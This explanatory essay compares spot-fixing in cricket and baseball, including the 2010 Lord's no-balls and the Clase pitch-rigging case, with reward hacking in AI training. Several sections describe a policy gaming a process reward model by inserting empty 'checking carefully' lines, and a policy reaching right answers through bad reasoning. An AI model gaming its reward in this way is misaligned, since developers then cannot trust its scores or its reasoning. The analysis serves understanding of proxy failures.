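# Why narrow measured events are easier to corrupt than overall outcomes

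## What makes a measured event easy to corrupt

In sports betting, prediction markets (exchanges where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens) and the training of AI models, money or a score depends on how somebody measures an event. The event can be as large as the result of a match or as small as one ball within it. Many people who regulate sport hold that small events are easier to corrupt. AI developers face a similar question when they decide whether to score each step of a model's work or only its result. Both choices concern granularity, the size of the unit that earns the payout or score.

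Cricket is the standard example. A bowler who steps over a line on the ground as he releases the ball has bowled a no-ball, which gives the other side a run. He can do this without help and almost without fail, and one run in a total of several hundred rarely matters. Bowlers did it for money at Lord's, in London, in 2010. Deliberately losing the match is much harder, because one bowler would have to undo the efforts of ten teammates who are trying to win, and the opponents might play badly anyway.

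Similarly, a language model working on a mathematics problem writes a series of intermediate lines and then an answer. A single line can look like sound reasoning and get a high mark without contributing to the solution. The answer is checked against the known solution, so it is harder to get a high mark for it without solving the problem. A model can still do so by guessing the answer or exploiting a flaw in the program that checks it.

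### Terms from betting and machine learning

Match-fixing means arranging the result or winning margin of a contest in advance. Spot-fixing means arranging one small event within the contest, with little or no effect on the result. *The perils of over criminalizing sports corruption* (Global Anticorruption Blog, 2021) gives the timing of a football match's first throw-in or corner as an example. A fixer can profit from such an event through a side bet, also called a prop bet or micro-bet, which *The Odds of Match Fixing* (Van Rompuy, 2015) defines as a bet on a specific part of a game, such as the number of corners or which player will get a yellow card.

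Point-shaving doesn't fit this division well. Players on the stronger team still win, but they deliberately keep their margin of victory below the margin bookmakers have set. This counts as match-fixing because the margin is part of the overall outcome, though the players give up no more than they would in many spot-fixes. The law can avoid the problem by covering both kinds of fixing. The treaty that the British government put before Parliament in June 2026, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Council of Europe Convention on the Manipulation of Sports Competitions* (2026), defines manipulation as an improper alteration of "the result or the course" of a competition.

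Reinforcement learning (RL) is training that makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a high score. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, since they treat it as a rule for choosing what to do next. The trainer can score only the final result, which is called outcome supervision, or score the intermediate steps, which is called process supervision. Some scores come from a verifier, a program that checks a final answer against a known answer or a test. Others come from a reward model, a second model trained to predict how good an output is. An outcome reward model scores a complete solution by whether its answer is likely to be right, and a process reward model scores each step.

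All of these scores stand in for something else. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) writes r* for what developers want and r̃ for the score that training uses, and calls the difference r* − r̃ the proxy gap. Reward hacking means earning a high score without achieving what the designers meant the score to measure, so r̃ goes up while r* goes down. Skalse and colleagues, cited in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025), call a proxy "unhackable" if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. Most practical scores probably fail this demanding standard.

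Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, made the point about monetary policy in 1975. In AI training, a high score tends to indicate real quality at first, but becomes a less reliable sign of it as optimisation continues. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who optimised against an imperfect reward model and found that performance under a stronger reward model eventually fell. Goodhart's law applies equally to coarse and fine measures, so it doesn't by itself show that narrow events are easier to corrupt than overall outcomes.

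### Five parts of the claim

Van Rompuy, a legal scholar, sets out the usual argument against side bets before testing it. The argument is that one person can easily manipulate the event, that the manipulation is difficult to prove, and that the cheat sacrifices less because the event has little or no effect on the match. The Council of Europe (2014) took a similar view in the explanatory report to its treaty, saying that the spread of new bet types had made manipulation easier to carry out and harder to detect. But Van Rompuy points out that earlier research relied on theoretical risk analysis, press anecdotes and interviews with parties who often had an interest in the answer. The argument also combines several claims that can be true or false independently, and it leaves out how much a fixer stands to win.

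A measured event is easier to corrupt when fewer people must cooperate. Huggins's history *Match-Fixing* (2018) notes that fixing is more attractive where a single competitor can manipulate the game. One person often controls a narrow event, but not always. In football, who scores next depends on attackers, defenders and a goalkeeper. One person can sometimes control a broad outcome too, since a singles tennis player can lose a whole match without anyone's help. A referee can come close to deciding a match, and *Match Fixing and Sports Betting in Football* (Deutscher, Humphreys and colleagues, 2017) describes referees as prime candidates for corruption because they combine strong influence with low pay. Referees in Germany's top football division earned €3,800 a match in 2009, with no base salary.

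A bowler who agrees to bowl a no-ball is almost certain to manage it, but a fix is less likely to succeed when it depends on several people. If four players are each 88% reliable, independently of one another, all four will do what they agreed only about 60% of the time. The authority of the people involved can matter more than their number. Hill (2009), in *To fix or not to fix?*, studied football fixes that clubs arranged among themselves, using interviews, a database of cases and taped phone calls of a corrupt Russian official. He compared referees, players and team officials as targets for a bribe and found that team officials offered the best chance of success.

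How much a fix changes the result depends on coupling, which is how strongly the narrow event affects the overall outcome. Huggins writes that players were happier to manipulate games when the result stayed the same. He traces this to the 1940s, when American bookmakers introduced the points spread and gave gamblers a reason to pay players to change the winning margin instead of losing the game. Coupling explains the appeal of point-shaving better than granularity does. Losing a whole match can also matter little to a team. In *Las apuestas*, an economic survey of sports betting, Forrest and Pérez recount how members of the Montpellier handball club, including the captain of the French national team, manipulated a match at the end of a season, apparently to earn extra money for their holidays.

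The Montpellier players got caught through their bets. An unusual number of people had bet on the match, and almost all of them came from the Montpellier region and backed Montpellier to lose. Fixing a narrow event may be harder to notice in the play but easier to notice in the betting. Deutscher and colleagues argue that the public is less alert to a dubious refereeing decision that adds a goal than to one that changes the winner. Robert Hoyzer, a German referee convicted of fraud, provides an example of decisions that change the winner. In a 2004 match he awarded Paderborn two penalties and sent off Hamburg's star striker, and Paderborn came from 0–2 down to win 4–2. In the betting, though, a narrow event can be more exposed. Few people bet on whether a match will have more or fewer than 0.5 or 1.5 goals, so, as Deutscher and colleagues note, a large stake there would probably look suspicious.

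A fixer's gain is limited by market depth, the amount of money a person can stake on an event without moving the odds or drawing attention. University of Liverpool's *Match fixing* explains that deep markets suit fixers because, like traders with inside information in any financial market, they can place larger bets before the price turns against them. Deutscher and colleagues reason from this that a fixer would favour the market on whether a football match has more or fewer than 2.5 goals. The goal total is neither a single incident nor the match result, but its market is one of the largest on the betting exchange they studied, and a referee or player can influence the total without doing anything glaring.

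Fixers can also profit from a small event without betting on it. According to *Match fixing, betting and gambling corruption in sport*, a guide by the consultancy iTrustSport, many people wrongly believe that cricket fixers bet on the obscure events they arrange. Fixers can use advance knowledge of those events to profit from short-term movements in the odds on the match itself. Where this works, a spot-fix can be profitable even if little money is bet on the event, because the fixers bet in the larger match market.

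### A break-even condition

Economists have modelled fixing as a weighing of costs and benefits for some time; Forrest, McHale and McAuley, in *Say It Ain’t So*, used such a model to pick out the markets and situations most open to corruption. A simple version puts the five parts into one line. Corruption pays when

qG > kB + L + pF

- q is the chance of delivering the event, and G the winnings if it happens.
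- k is the number of actors who must cooperate, and B the bribe for each.
- L is the loss from a worse result, such as a forgone win bonus.
- pF is the expected penalty: the chance of getting caught times the cost of getting caught.

The fixer has to compensate each actor for L and pF or nobody will take part, so B is best read as what each actor wants on top of that compensation. Visibility affects p, and market depth affects G.

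The table uses invented numbers to compare a baseball pitcher who throws one bad pitch on request with four players who try to lose a game.

| | One pitch | Match result, shallow market | Match result, deep market |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| G | $30,000 | $30,000 | $300,000 |
| k | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| B | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| L | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| pF | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
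| Expected winnings, qG | $28,500 | $18,000 | $180,000 |
| Total cost | $15,000 | $35,000 | $35,000 |
| Does it pay? | Yes | No | Yes |

With equal winnings on offer, only the pitch is worth fixing. But if the winnings on the match rise to $300,000, as a deep market allows, fixing the result has an expected profit of $145,000, compared with $13,500 for the pitch. Fixing the match becomes profitable once the winnings, G, exceed about $58,000. Fixing the pitch becomes unprofitable if the side market is so thin that G falls below about $15,800, however easy the pitch is to throw. The event that is easier to corrupt may therefore not be the one more worth corrupting.

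The condition leaves out the stake, which the fixer loses when the fix fails, so it overstates the profit from unreliable fixes. At even odds the stake equals the winnings, and subtracting the expected loss reduces the profit to $12,000 on the pitch and $25,000 on the deep-market match. All three verdicts stay the same, but the match's advantage shrinks from more than tenfold to about twofold.

Two published models show what else the line simplifies. *The Sports Bribery Act*, by Holden and Rodenberg, models the athlete's decision. For an athlete who is indifferent to risk, its formula reduces to (1 − p)qG − p(F + R) + C > 0, where G is now the athlete's own gain, R covers civil, criminal and reputational penalties, and C is how the athlete feels about cheating itself. The factor (1 − p) appears because an athlete who gets caught does not keep the money. A strong distaste for cheating makes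 C negative, and a bribe has to offset it.

Bag and Saha (2016), in *Match-Fixing in a Monopoly Betting Market*, derive the smallest bribe a player will accept. In their model, a player earns a reward w if the team wins, and the fixer pays the bribe b only if it loses. A losing team is investigated with probability α, and a corrupt player is then fined f. Underperforming shifts probability from winning, which pays the player w, to losing, which pays b − αf on average. The player therefore accepts when b is at least w + αf, whatever the team's original chance of winning. If the same reasoning is applied to a spot-fix that doesn't affect the result, w drops out because the player can take the bribe and still collect the win bonus. The fixer then only has to cover the expected fine. This is probably the strongest theoretical reason to expect narrow events to be cheap to fix, and it depends entirely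 on the event being weakly coupled to the result.

Reported sums suggest that G can far exceed the costs. Forrest and Pérez report that in one Italian football scandal, prosecutors found that a fixer had paid €600,000 for a single match and made about €8 million from bets on the total number of goals. Betting agents said in 2012 that they could place up to €300,000 on a match in the Belgian second division, where players earn little and bribes are correspondingly small.

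### Where the analogy with AI training is weak

A policy in training isn't bribed, has no teammates to recruit and no career to lose, and need not intend anything. Most of the terms on the right-hand side of the condition therefore don't apply, and the remaining terms on the left-hand side work differently.

In the training loop that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes, the policy produces outputs, a reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose a policy adds a line such as "checking this step carefully" to one solution in a hundred, without checking anything, and the reward model happens to give those solutions higher scores. The next update makes the line somewhat more common, and after enough updates it may appear in every solution. Training finds this exploit by searching through outputs, whereas a fixer would plan it. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent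 Automated Research Systems* (2026) interprets the research on reward hacking as agreeing that the gap between score and goal widens under optimisation pressure and is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimiser intends. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a larger optimisation budget exploits a wider gap.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart's law into four variants, which help distinguish match-fixing from failures in training. Match-fixing is an example of the adversarial variant, in which somebody sets out to exploit the measure. Training can fail through the extremal variant alone, in which a relation that held for ordinary outputs breaks down for unusual ones. Penalties and moral education may deter a bowler, but they have no effect on an extremal failure unless the trainer builds the penalty into the score.

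Training also has no obvious equivalent of a thin betting market. A fixer who arranges a no-ball may struggle to bet much on it, whereas a policy under process supervision can collect a score on every step of every solution. Corruption may also go unnoticed in training. A bookmaker who loses money on an odd pattern of bets has a reason to investigate, but *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* observes that the proxy alone cannot reveal the failure in training, because the proxy score is improving.

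Coupling carries over best. If a trainer scores only the steps, a wrong final answer doesn't reduce the policy's reward, so L is zero by design, much as it is for the bowler. Training on step scores alone has produced failures of this kind. If the trainer also scores the answer, the policy loses reward when steps that look good don't lead to a correct answer. Scoring only the answer has a corresponding weakness. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* cites a proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimising a limited set of measured qualities must under-invest in the unmeasured ones. An answer-only score doesn't measure the reasoning, so a policy can earn full reward for reaching the right answer through bad reasoning.

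## The Lord's no-balls, 2010

A Test match, the longest form of cricket, is played between two national teams and can last five days. Bowlers deliver the ball in sets of six, called overs, and the fielding captain chooses who bowls each over. When the umpire calls a no-ball for overstepping, the batting side gets a run and an extra delivery, and the bowler has fewer ways to get the batsman out on the no-ball.

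A few deliberate no-balls add very little to a Test match score. Pakistan's bowlers conceded three runs this way at Lord's in August 2010. England's Jonathan Trott and Stuart Broad put on 332 runs together in the same innings.

### The sting

Mazher Mahmood, an undercover reporter for the British Sunday newspaper the *News of the World*, posed as a businessman with links to a betting syndicate. *Amir & Anor, R v* (2011), the Court of Appeal's judgment on two of the players' sentences, records that on 18 August Mahmood asked Mazhar Majeed, an agent for several Pakistan players, to show that he could fix events by arranging two no-balls for £10,000. Mahmood handed over the money the next evening. In recordings quoted in the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *Salman Butt v. International Cricket Council* (2013), he told Majeed that the no-balls would indicate to his backers that the arrangement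 was real, and "Then they'll invest big".

Pakistan were then playing at the Oval, another London ground. On the morning of 20 August Majeed called off the no-balls. The coach had just spent half an hour talking to the fast bowlers about the runs they were giving away through such errors, and Majeed thought two more would look too suspicious. He offered a maiden over instead, in which Pakistan's captain, Salman Butt, would bat through six balls without scoring. Butt failed to do it, though the Court of Appeal did not think he had repented. A batsman facing a hard, new ball can't guarantee that he won't score, because the ball may fly off the edge of his bat.

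Mahmood refused to pay more until he saw a result. Majeed called £10,000 "peanuts" and offered to return it, but they reached a deal, and on 25 August Mahmood gave him £140,000 in cash. Majeed then named three balls that would be no-balls in the Test starting at Lord's the next day. As promised, Mohammad Amir bowled a no-ball on the first ball of the third over, and Mohammad Asif bowled one on the last ball of the tenth. Rain ended play before Amir could bowl the third, so Majeed rearranged it for the following day, when Amir bowled it.

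Of the five no-balls that Majeed promised across the two matches, the bowlers delivered two on time, one a day late and two not at all. The bowlers had no difficulty overstepping, but the weather delayed one no-ball and fear of attracting attention led to the cancellation of two. A fixer can therefore be much less likely to get the event he has paid for than the player is to produce it when he tries.

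Butt's part was to make the timing certain. Majeed assured Mahmood that the captain knew about the plan and would bring the right bowlers on. The tribunal that heard the case for the International Cricket Council (ICC), the sport's world governing body, agreed that the fix could not be guaranteed without him. One player is enough to bowl a no-ball at some point, but naming the exact ball the night before took the captain as well. This qualifies a common view of spot-fixing. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported the betting journalist Ed Hawkins as saying that match-fixing needs at least one of the captains but spot-fixing needs only one corrupt player.

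### Sentences and bans

The ICC tribunal ruled in February 2011. In November the trial judge jailed all four men for conspiring to give or accept corrupt payments and to cheat at gambling (*Justice Jeremy Cooke's sentence*). Majeed and Amir had pleaded guilty, and a jury had convicted Butt and Asif.

| | Role | Prison sentence | Ban from cricket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majeed | Agent | 2 years 8 months | None (not a player) |
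| Butt | Captain | 2 years 6 months | 10 years, 5 suspended |
| Asif | Bowler, one no-ball | 1 year | 7 years, 2 suspended |
| Amir | Bowler, two no-balls | 6 months | 5 years |

The details of the bans come from ESPNcricinfo's *ICC Tribunal Statement* (2011), which reproduces the tribunal's announcement. The Court of Appeal described two years of Amir's ban as suspended, but the tribunal suspended none of it. The tribunal dismissed the charge that Butt had agreed to bat out the maiden over and found only that he had failed to report the approach, but Cooke treated Butt as having agreed to bat out the over.

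Butt and Amir appealed against their prison sentences and lost. Butt also asked the Court of Arbitration for Sport to shorten his ban, arguing that three no-balls had little or no effect on the match. The panel replied that the tribunal had already taken this into account, and that five years was the minimum for the offence. The players gave up almost nothing on the field but risked their careers, so in the break-even condition L was close to zero and F was very large.

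### Whether anyone bet

No bet on these no-balls appears in the court documents. Cooke found that nobody had placed a cheating bet using the information Majeed gave to Mahmood, who was not a gambler. But telephone records showed Majeed also passing information about both Tests to people in India and Dubai, and Cooke thought this could only have been for gambling. He said there was no evidence of whether those people made any money from it.

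The convictions for conspiring to cheat at gambling don't show whether any bookmaker lost money either, because a jury could convict without deciding that. Under English law, a person commits the offence by doing anything for the purpose of helping somebody else to cheat. Majeed argued on appeal that any gambling would have taken place abroad, beyond the reach of the English courts. The Court of Appeal rejected this in *R v Majeed and R v Westfield* (2012) because the offence "was complete before any bet was placed".

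Cooke did mention individuals in India making £40,000 to £50,000 on each no-ball, but this is weak evidence that anybody won such sums. He began the sentence with "On your say-so", addressed to Majeed, which most likely means that he was repeating Majeed's claim. Elsewhere he treated much of what Majeed told Mahmood as sales talk. Hawkins, in *For the better*, an essay for the cricket annual *Wisden*, quotes the figure as Cooke's own statement and calls it impossible.

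### The no-ball as proof of control

The ICC tribunal concluded that the no-balls were "intended basically as a trial run". In its view, they were meant to show Mahmood that Majeed was not bragging when he said he had Pakistan players in his pocket, rather than to influence the match or, basically, to be bet on.

The payments fit this reading. The £140,000 was a deposit against future information, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport accepted that it did not pay for the information about Lord's. According to Cooke, Majeed was to draw on the deposit as he gave Mahmood information about "brackets", bets on how many runs a team will score in a set number of overs. Majeed quoted £50,000 to £80,000 to fix a bracket and £1 million to fix the result of a Test, compared with about £10,000 for a no-ball. These were asking prices, but they suggest that he saw the no-ball as the cheap item that would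 help him sell the rest.

A no-ball named in advance is also unusually strong evidence that an agent controls the players. The statistician Frank Duckworth estimated, with caveats, that the odds against guessing the Lord's sequence were 512,000 to 1, which is the result of giving each of the three no-balls a 1-in-80 chance and multiplying. Suppose a buyer initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the agent has this control, and that an agent who has it will always deliver. One correctly named no-ball should raise the buyer's estimate to about 45%, and two should raise it above 98%. Correctly predicting a defeat that had an even chance of happening anyway should raise it from 1% to only about 2%. The no-ball is more convincing because it is unlikely to happen at the named moment by chance, yet a player can bowl one whenever he likes.

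This case may not be typical, because Mahmood proposed the test. As a reporter, he needed something readers could check against the television pictures, and a real syndicate might have asked for something else. Butt's lawyers argued that the no-balls would never have happened without the undercover operation. The recordings therefore show that an agent could sell a demonstration of this kind, but not that gamblers usually buy one. Majeed's contacts abroad may also have wanted proof, or they may have wanted to bet, and the evidence doesn't show which.

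The demonstration also did not prove to a buyer that the players would fix a match. A bowler who will concede one run for money may still refuse to lose a match, because losing would harm him and his teammates far more. Carpenter (2013), in *English match-fixing scandals*, describes spot-fixing as a common gateway through which fixers persuade players to fix matches, but nobody showed that this had happened here. Cooke was sure there was some truth in Majeed's boasts about earlier fixes. He also noted that Amir had discussed fixing brackets at the Oval with somebody other than Majeed, but he saw no evidence that those brackets were fixed.

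### The objection that spot-fixing cannot pay

Quartz's *UK tabloids are up in arms*, which discusses Mahmood's stings on cricketers and footballers, argues that nobody can make serious money from spot-fixing. Players have a lot to lose, so they are expensive to recruit, and the fixer needs either a large stake or long odds to recover the cost. Bookmakers will refuse a large stake on a trivial event, and they have learned to spot the unusual pattern created by splitting it into many small bets. Longer odds require a more specific bet, such as a red card for a named player within a particular 20 minutes, which only somebody with inside information is likely to want.

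A market deep enough to repay £10,000 a ball seems unlikely, even among the illegal bookmakers in Asia that fixers are usually said to use. Hawkins spent several weeks with an illegal bookmaker in India and found a highly organised market that offered only four bets: the match result, the runs in an innings, brackets, and whether the team that was favourite at the lunch or innings break would go on to win. His host told him that no bookmaker in the world would take a large bet on a no-ball. Cooke, however, cited trial evidence that people did bet on no-balls in unlawful markets, mostly abroad. Private bets between acquaintances are hard to rule out.

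If so, the best-known case of spot-fixing was probably never a way to win bets on the no-balls. In the break-even condition, G would be close to zero for a gambler betting on no-balls, while Majeed's gain came from a customer who hoped to profit in larger markets. A ban on no-ball betting would not have stopped him, because the demonstration would have worked whether or not anyone could bet on the no-balls.

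Quartz's broader claim, that spot-fixing cannot pay in general, is harder to accept. Hawkins (2013), in *Fixing?*, explains how fixing a small event can make money in a larger betting market. Suppose a bowler in a short-form match agrees to concede more than 13 runs in one over. Gamblers can bet on whether the first six overs will produce more or fewer runs than a set figure, usually around 42 to 45. Somebody who knows about the bad over can bet on more, spreading the money among friends and many bookmakers. The syndicates that set the odds can make even more by setting the figure so high that most customers bet on fewer. One bad over changes the total enough to affect these bets, whereas a no-ball adds only one run.

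In September 2009, with no reporter involved, Mervyn Westfield, who bowled for the English county Essex, accepted £6,000 to concede a minimum number of runs, which he remembered as 12, in his first over of a televised match. He conceded 10 and received the money anyway. When sentencing him in *R v Mervyn Westfield*, Morris (2012) contrasted the case with Lord's. Bowlers control whether they bowl a no-ball, but the runs in an over also depend on the batsmen and fielders, which makes them harder to guarantee. Morris inferred that whoever paid Westfield had used an overseas or illegal betting market. In cricket, then, the no-ball was the event a bowler could control most completely, but it was close to worthless as a bet, so fixers who wanted to win money had to bet on less reliable events.

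### How the fix came to light

*One step too far* (Hameed and Anis, 2015) reports that the newspaper told police which balls would be no-balls before the bowlers delivered them. On 28 August officers searched the team's hotel and found £2,500 of Mahmood's marked £50 notes in Butt's room and £1,500 in Amir's. The newspaper exposed the fix the next day.

People at the ground noticed Amir's no-balls. Experienced observers told the court they had never seen larger ones in Test cricket, and the Court of Appeal concluded that he had made sure the umpire could not miss them. But the no-balls could be explained innocently. After the first, Butt sprinkled sawdust where Amir's foot landed, as if he had slipped on the wet ground. After the second, a squad member, Tanvir Ahmed, asked Amir what he had been doing. Amir shrugged and said he had wanted to frighten Trott, who was hitting him around the ground.

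Majeed worried more about drawing attention than the bowlers seem to have. He called off the Oval no-balls and warned Mahmood that Amir might skip the third no-ball at Lord's because England were losing wickets quickly. If a batsman got out to a no-ball, the dismissal wouldn't count and everybody would look at the replay.

Without the recordings, the no-balls would probably have passed as bad bowling. Pakistan's bowlers had been giving away so many extra runs that their coach had lectured them about it. The long odds that Duckworth calculated count as evidence only because Majeed had named the balls beforehand. If nobody bet on them, no bookmaker had a loss to investigate. Westfield's fix also went unnoticed on the field. It came out months later because he had tipped a bag of £50 notes onto his bed in front of a teammate, who told other players.

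## The Cleveland Guardians' rigged pitches

There is no evidence that anybody won a bet on the Lord's no-balls. But licensed American sportsbooks take bets on events just as small. Gamblers won hundreds of thousands of dollars betting on pitches thrown by Emmanuel Clase of the Cleveland Guardians, a Major League Baseball (MLB) team.

A pitch counts as a strike if it passes through the strike zone, an area above home plate roughly between the batter's knees and chest, or if the batter swings and misses. If it misses the zone and the batter doesn't swing, it is a ball. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let him walk to first base. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2025), gamblers could bet on whether a single pitch would be a ball (a pitch that hit the batter also counted) or a strike, and on whether it would be faster or slower than a set speed, such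 as 94.95 miles per hour. They could also combine bets in a parlay, which pays more but only if every bet wins.

### What one pitcher controls

A pitcher chooses how fast to throw, and he can make a ball almost certain by bouncing the pitch in the dirt, though a bet on a ball still loses if the batter swings. On 28 May 2025, against the Los Angeles Dodgers, two gamblers bet about $4,000 that a pitch from Clase would be a ball. He threw it outside the zone, but the batter swung and the gamblers lost. Clase sent one of them a picture of a sad puppy after the game, even though the Guardians had won.

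A pitcher can rig a bet on pitch speed without pitching any worse. On 19 May 2023, gamblers won about $27,000 because a Clase pitch was faster than 94.95 mph. He threw most of his pitches hard, so throwing this one hard probably didn't put him at a disadvantage. He only had to choose the pitch beforehand and tell somebody.

Clase was a closer, a relief pitcher who usually comes on in the last inning to protect a narrow lead, and his manager decided when he pitched. CBS Sports' *Guardians closer Emmanuel Clase participated in rigged pitch scheme during playoff game* reports an allegation that at least three times he planned to throw a ball on purpose but never got into the game. A starting pitcher is more predictable because, unless something goes wrong early, he will throw the first pitch of the second inning, and gamblers can bet on that pitch before the game begins.

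One bad pitch seldom changes a game, because a batter walks only after four balls. Prosecutors said Clase rigged his first pitch of the ninth inning in a playoff game against the Detroit Tigers. The pitch bounced in front of the plate, but he got all three batters out and the Guardians won 7–0.

A deliberate ball can sometimes hurt the pitcher's team, since a batter who is one ball ahead can wait for a pitch he likes. Prosecutors also accused Clase's teammate Luis Ortiz, a starter, of deliberately throwing a ball to Pedro Pages of the St. Louis Cardinals. Pages hit a home run later in the same at-bat, according to Inquisitr's *Brooklyn jury finds Guardians' Emmanuel Clase guilty on all 4 conspiracy counts* (2026), an AI-assisted digest of other outlets' reports. He might have hit it even without the extra ball.

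### From text message to payout

Early in 2023 a longtime friend from the Dominican Republic moved in with Clase and began attending his games. Prosecutors said that Clase soon began agreeing to throw particular pitches and that the friend passed the information to other gamblers (Tribune Chronicle, *Cleveland Guardian pitchers convicted in gambling conspiracy*, 2026). Several small-time gamblers testified at trial that they had bet on these tips, which Clase shared with three members of his inner circle.

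According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the pitch was usually a ball or a slider, which is slower than Clase's cutter. It was often his first pitch to a batter after he entered the game. Some arrangements were made very late. On 26 April 2025, Clase texted a gambler during a game, although MLB bans players from using phones during games, with limited exceptions. The two then spoke for about two minutes. Four minutes later, the gamblers won about $11,000 by betting that a pitch would be slower than 97.95 mph. Bloomberg Law's *MLB Pitcher Used 'Rooster' Texts to Tip Off Bettors, US Says* (2026) reports that prosecutors later retrieved messages with code words such as "rooster" and "chicken".

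The gamblers spread their bets across several people and accounts. One had two accounts of his own and a third that someone else opened for him. Another testified that he used his wife's account at DraftKings, a large sportsbook, to increase his winnings, according to Meridiano's *Red de apuestas y datos privilegiados* (2026).

The first indictment cited nine games against Clase:

| Date | What the gamblers bet on | Approximate result |
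|---|---|---|
| 19 May 2023 | Faster than 94.95 mph | Won $27,000 |
| 3 June 2023 | Ball, slower than 94.95 mph | Won $38,000 |
| 7 June 2023 | Ball, slower than 94.95 mph | Won $58,000 |
| 12 April 2025 | Ball, slower than 98.45 mph | Won $15,000 |
| 26 April 2025 | Slower than 97.95 mph | Won $11,000 |
| 11 May 2025 | Ball | Won $11,000 |
| 13 May 2025 | Ball, slower than 99.45 mph | Won $3,500 |
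| 17 May 2025 | Ball, slower than 97.95 mph | Won $10,000 |
| 28 May 2025 | Ball | Lost $4,000 |

The winning pitches brought in an average of $41,000 in 2023 but only about $10,000 in 2025. This may be partly because sportsbooks often restrict customers who keep winning.

### What the pitchers received

The first payment to Clase in the indictment dates from April 2025, almost two years after the first pitch it cites. He then asked a gambler to send some of the winnings to the Dominican Republic for repairs at his country house. In closing arguments, the prosecutor Eric Silverberg said that Clase had found a way to be a hero to his friends without spending his own money. B in the break-even condition may therefore have been close to zero for much of the scheme.

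The indictment gives all three figures, the stakes, payouts and bribes, for only two pitches, both of which it attributed to Ortiz. The jury acquitted him of the fraud and bribery charges, so these figures describe an unproven allegation.

| | 15 June 2025 | 27 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | $13,000 | $18,000 |
| Payout, including stakes | $26,000 | $37,000 |
| Profit on the bets | $13,000 | $19,000 |
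| Alleged bribe to Ortiz | $5,000 | $7,000 |
| Alleged bribe to Clase for arranging the pitch | $5,000 | $7,000 |
| Left for the gamblers | $3,000 | $5,000 |

On these figures, the bribes took most of the profit. If the gamblers owed the bribes whether or not the pitch was a ball, the June 15 fix would have had to work at least 88% of the time to break even on average. If they paid only for a successful pitch, 81% would have been enough. One gambler placed a set of parlays that relied on eight Clase pitches being balls, and about seven of them were. A fix that reliable can barely pay for itself when the bribes are so large compared with the bets.

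Prosecutors said that the gamblers won at least $460,000, with $400,000 coming from bets on Clase's pitches and $60,000 from bets on Ortiz's. This probably overstates the profit, because the two payouts on Ortiz's pitches, which totaled $63,000, included $31,000 of the gamblers' own stakes. The remaining $32,000 is what a bettor testified to winning on the two pitches, according to Meridiano's *MLB* (2026).

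Clase may have made more than his fee on the second pitch, because prosecutors said he supplied $15,000 in cash to bet on it. His gains still look tiny beside what he stood to lose. Front Office Sports reports that his contract was worth $20 million and that Ortiz's salary was $782,600. If a player would lose even $5 million when caught, taking $12,000 in bribes makes financial sense only if the chance of being caught is below about 1 in 400. Clase must have thought detection extremely unlikely, or not weighed the risk this way.

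### Nine games or 48

The winning bets in the nine games add up to $173,500, less than half of the $400,000 that the same indictment attributed to Clase's pitches. If the larger figure is right, there must have been more rigged pitches.

In February 2026 Ortiz's lawyers asked for a separate trial, arguing that the evidence against Clase would prejudice the jury against their client. ESPN reported that their filing mentioned an accusation that Clase had rigged pitches in 48 games over 26 months. James (2026), in *Clase Alleged Pitch-Fixing Might Have Been Broader Than Federal Indictments Revealed*, notes that the number had been redacted from the court docket by the next day, and that another filing put at least 250 pitches in question. *Emmanuel Clase's pitch-rigging more frequent than believed* (Field Level Media, 2026) explains that the lawyers wanted to sharpen the contrast between Clase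 and Ortiz, who was accused over only two games.

A week later, prosecutors unsealed a revised indictment that added at least five games. It listed 15 rigged pitches, according to Field Level Media's *Feds allege Guardians P Emmanuel Clase fixed pitch in playoff game* (2026), and the number had reached 18 by the trial. The 18 pitches are better supported than the 48 games, because prosecutors had to defend that number in front of a jury. The 48 games may include some where gamblers bet on a tip but little other evidence survived. Still, 48 may be closer to the true scale, since $400,000 over 48 games is about $8,300 a game, not far from what the gamblers were winning in 2025.

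### The verdict and the defence

On 7 December 2026, after a month-long trial, a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted Clase on all four conspiracy counts: wire fraud against the sportsbooks, honest services wire fraud, sports bribery and money laundering. The honest services charge concerned bribes that deprived his team and MLB of the honest work he owed them. The jury convicted Ortiz only of money laundering conspiracy and acquitted him of the other three. It also convicted Robinson Vasquez, a gambler and associate of Clase, of wire fraud conspiracy. The judge has not yet set a sentencing date.

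Ortiz plans to appeal. One of his lawyers, Paul Flannery, said the jury had rejected the allegation that Ortiz ever threw a rigged pitch. The prosecution failed to prove that he had conspired to rig the two pitches, although an acquittal doesn't establish that both were honest. Defector's *Emmanuel Clase And Luis Ortiz's Guilty Verdict Doesn't Solve Anything* (2026) points out that the jury also didn't have to decide whether each of Clase's 18 pitches was rigged.

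Clase's lawyer, Michael Ferrara, argued that a conman was responsible for the bets and that Clase had taken part unknowingly. The defence said that scouting and strategy explained the pitches, and that two of Clase's associates had duped the bettors. His lawyers also asked why he would risk a lucrative career for a few thousand dollars. Silverberg told the jury that Clase's bank account had dwindled to less than $3,500 and that he owed American Express $62,000. According to InGame, Clase's lawyers insisted that the coded messages were about real birds, since he owns fighting cocks in the Dominican Republic, where cockfighting is legal. For Ortiz, Elizabeth Geddes told jurors that none of the trial's 20,000 exhibits showed him communicating with a bettor.

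A conman selling invented tips should have been wrong about as often as any other guesser. The parlays that got about seven of eight pitches right are some evidence against that explanation, but not overwhelming, because a guesser with even chances would do at least that well about once in 28 attempts. The texts and calls just before the pitches are harder to explain if the tips were invented. TSN's *Prosecutor says Guardians pitchers Clase, Ortiz made so-so gamblers great* reports the prosecution's summary that the pitchers had turned pedestrian gamblers into the luckiest in the world.

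### Ordinary pitches and unusual bets

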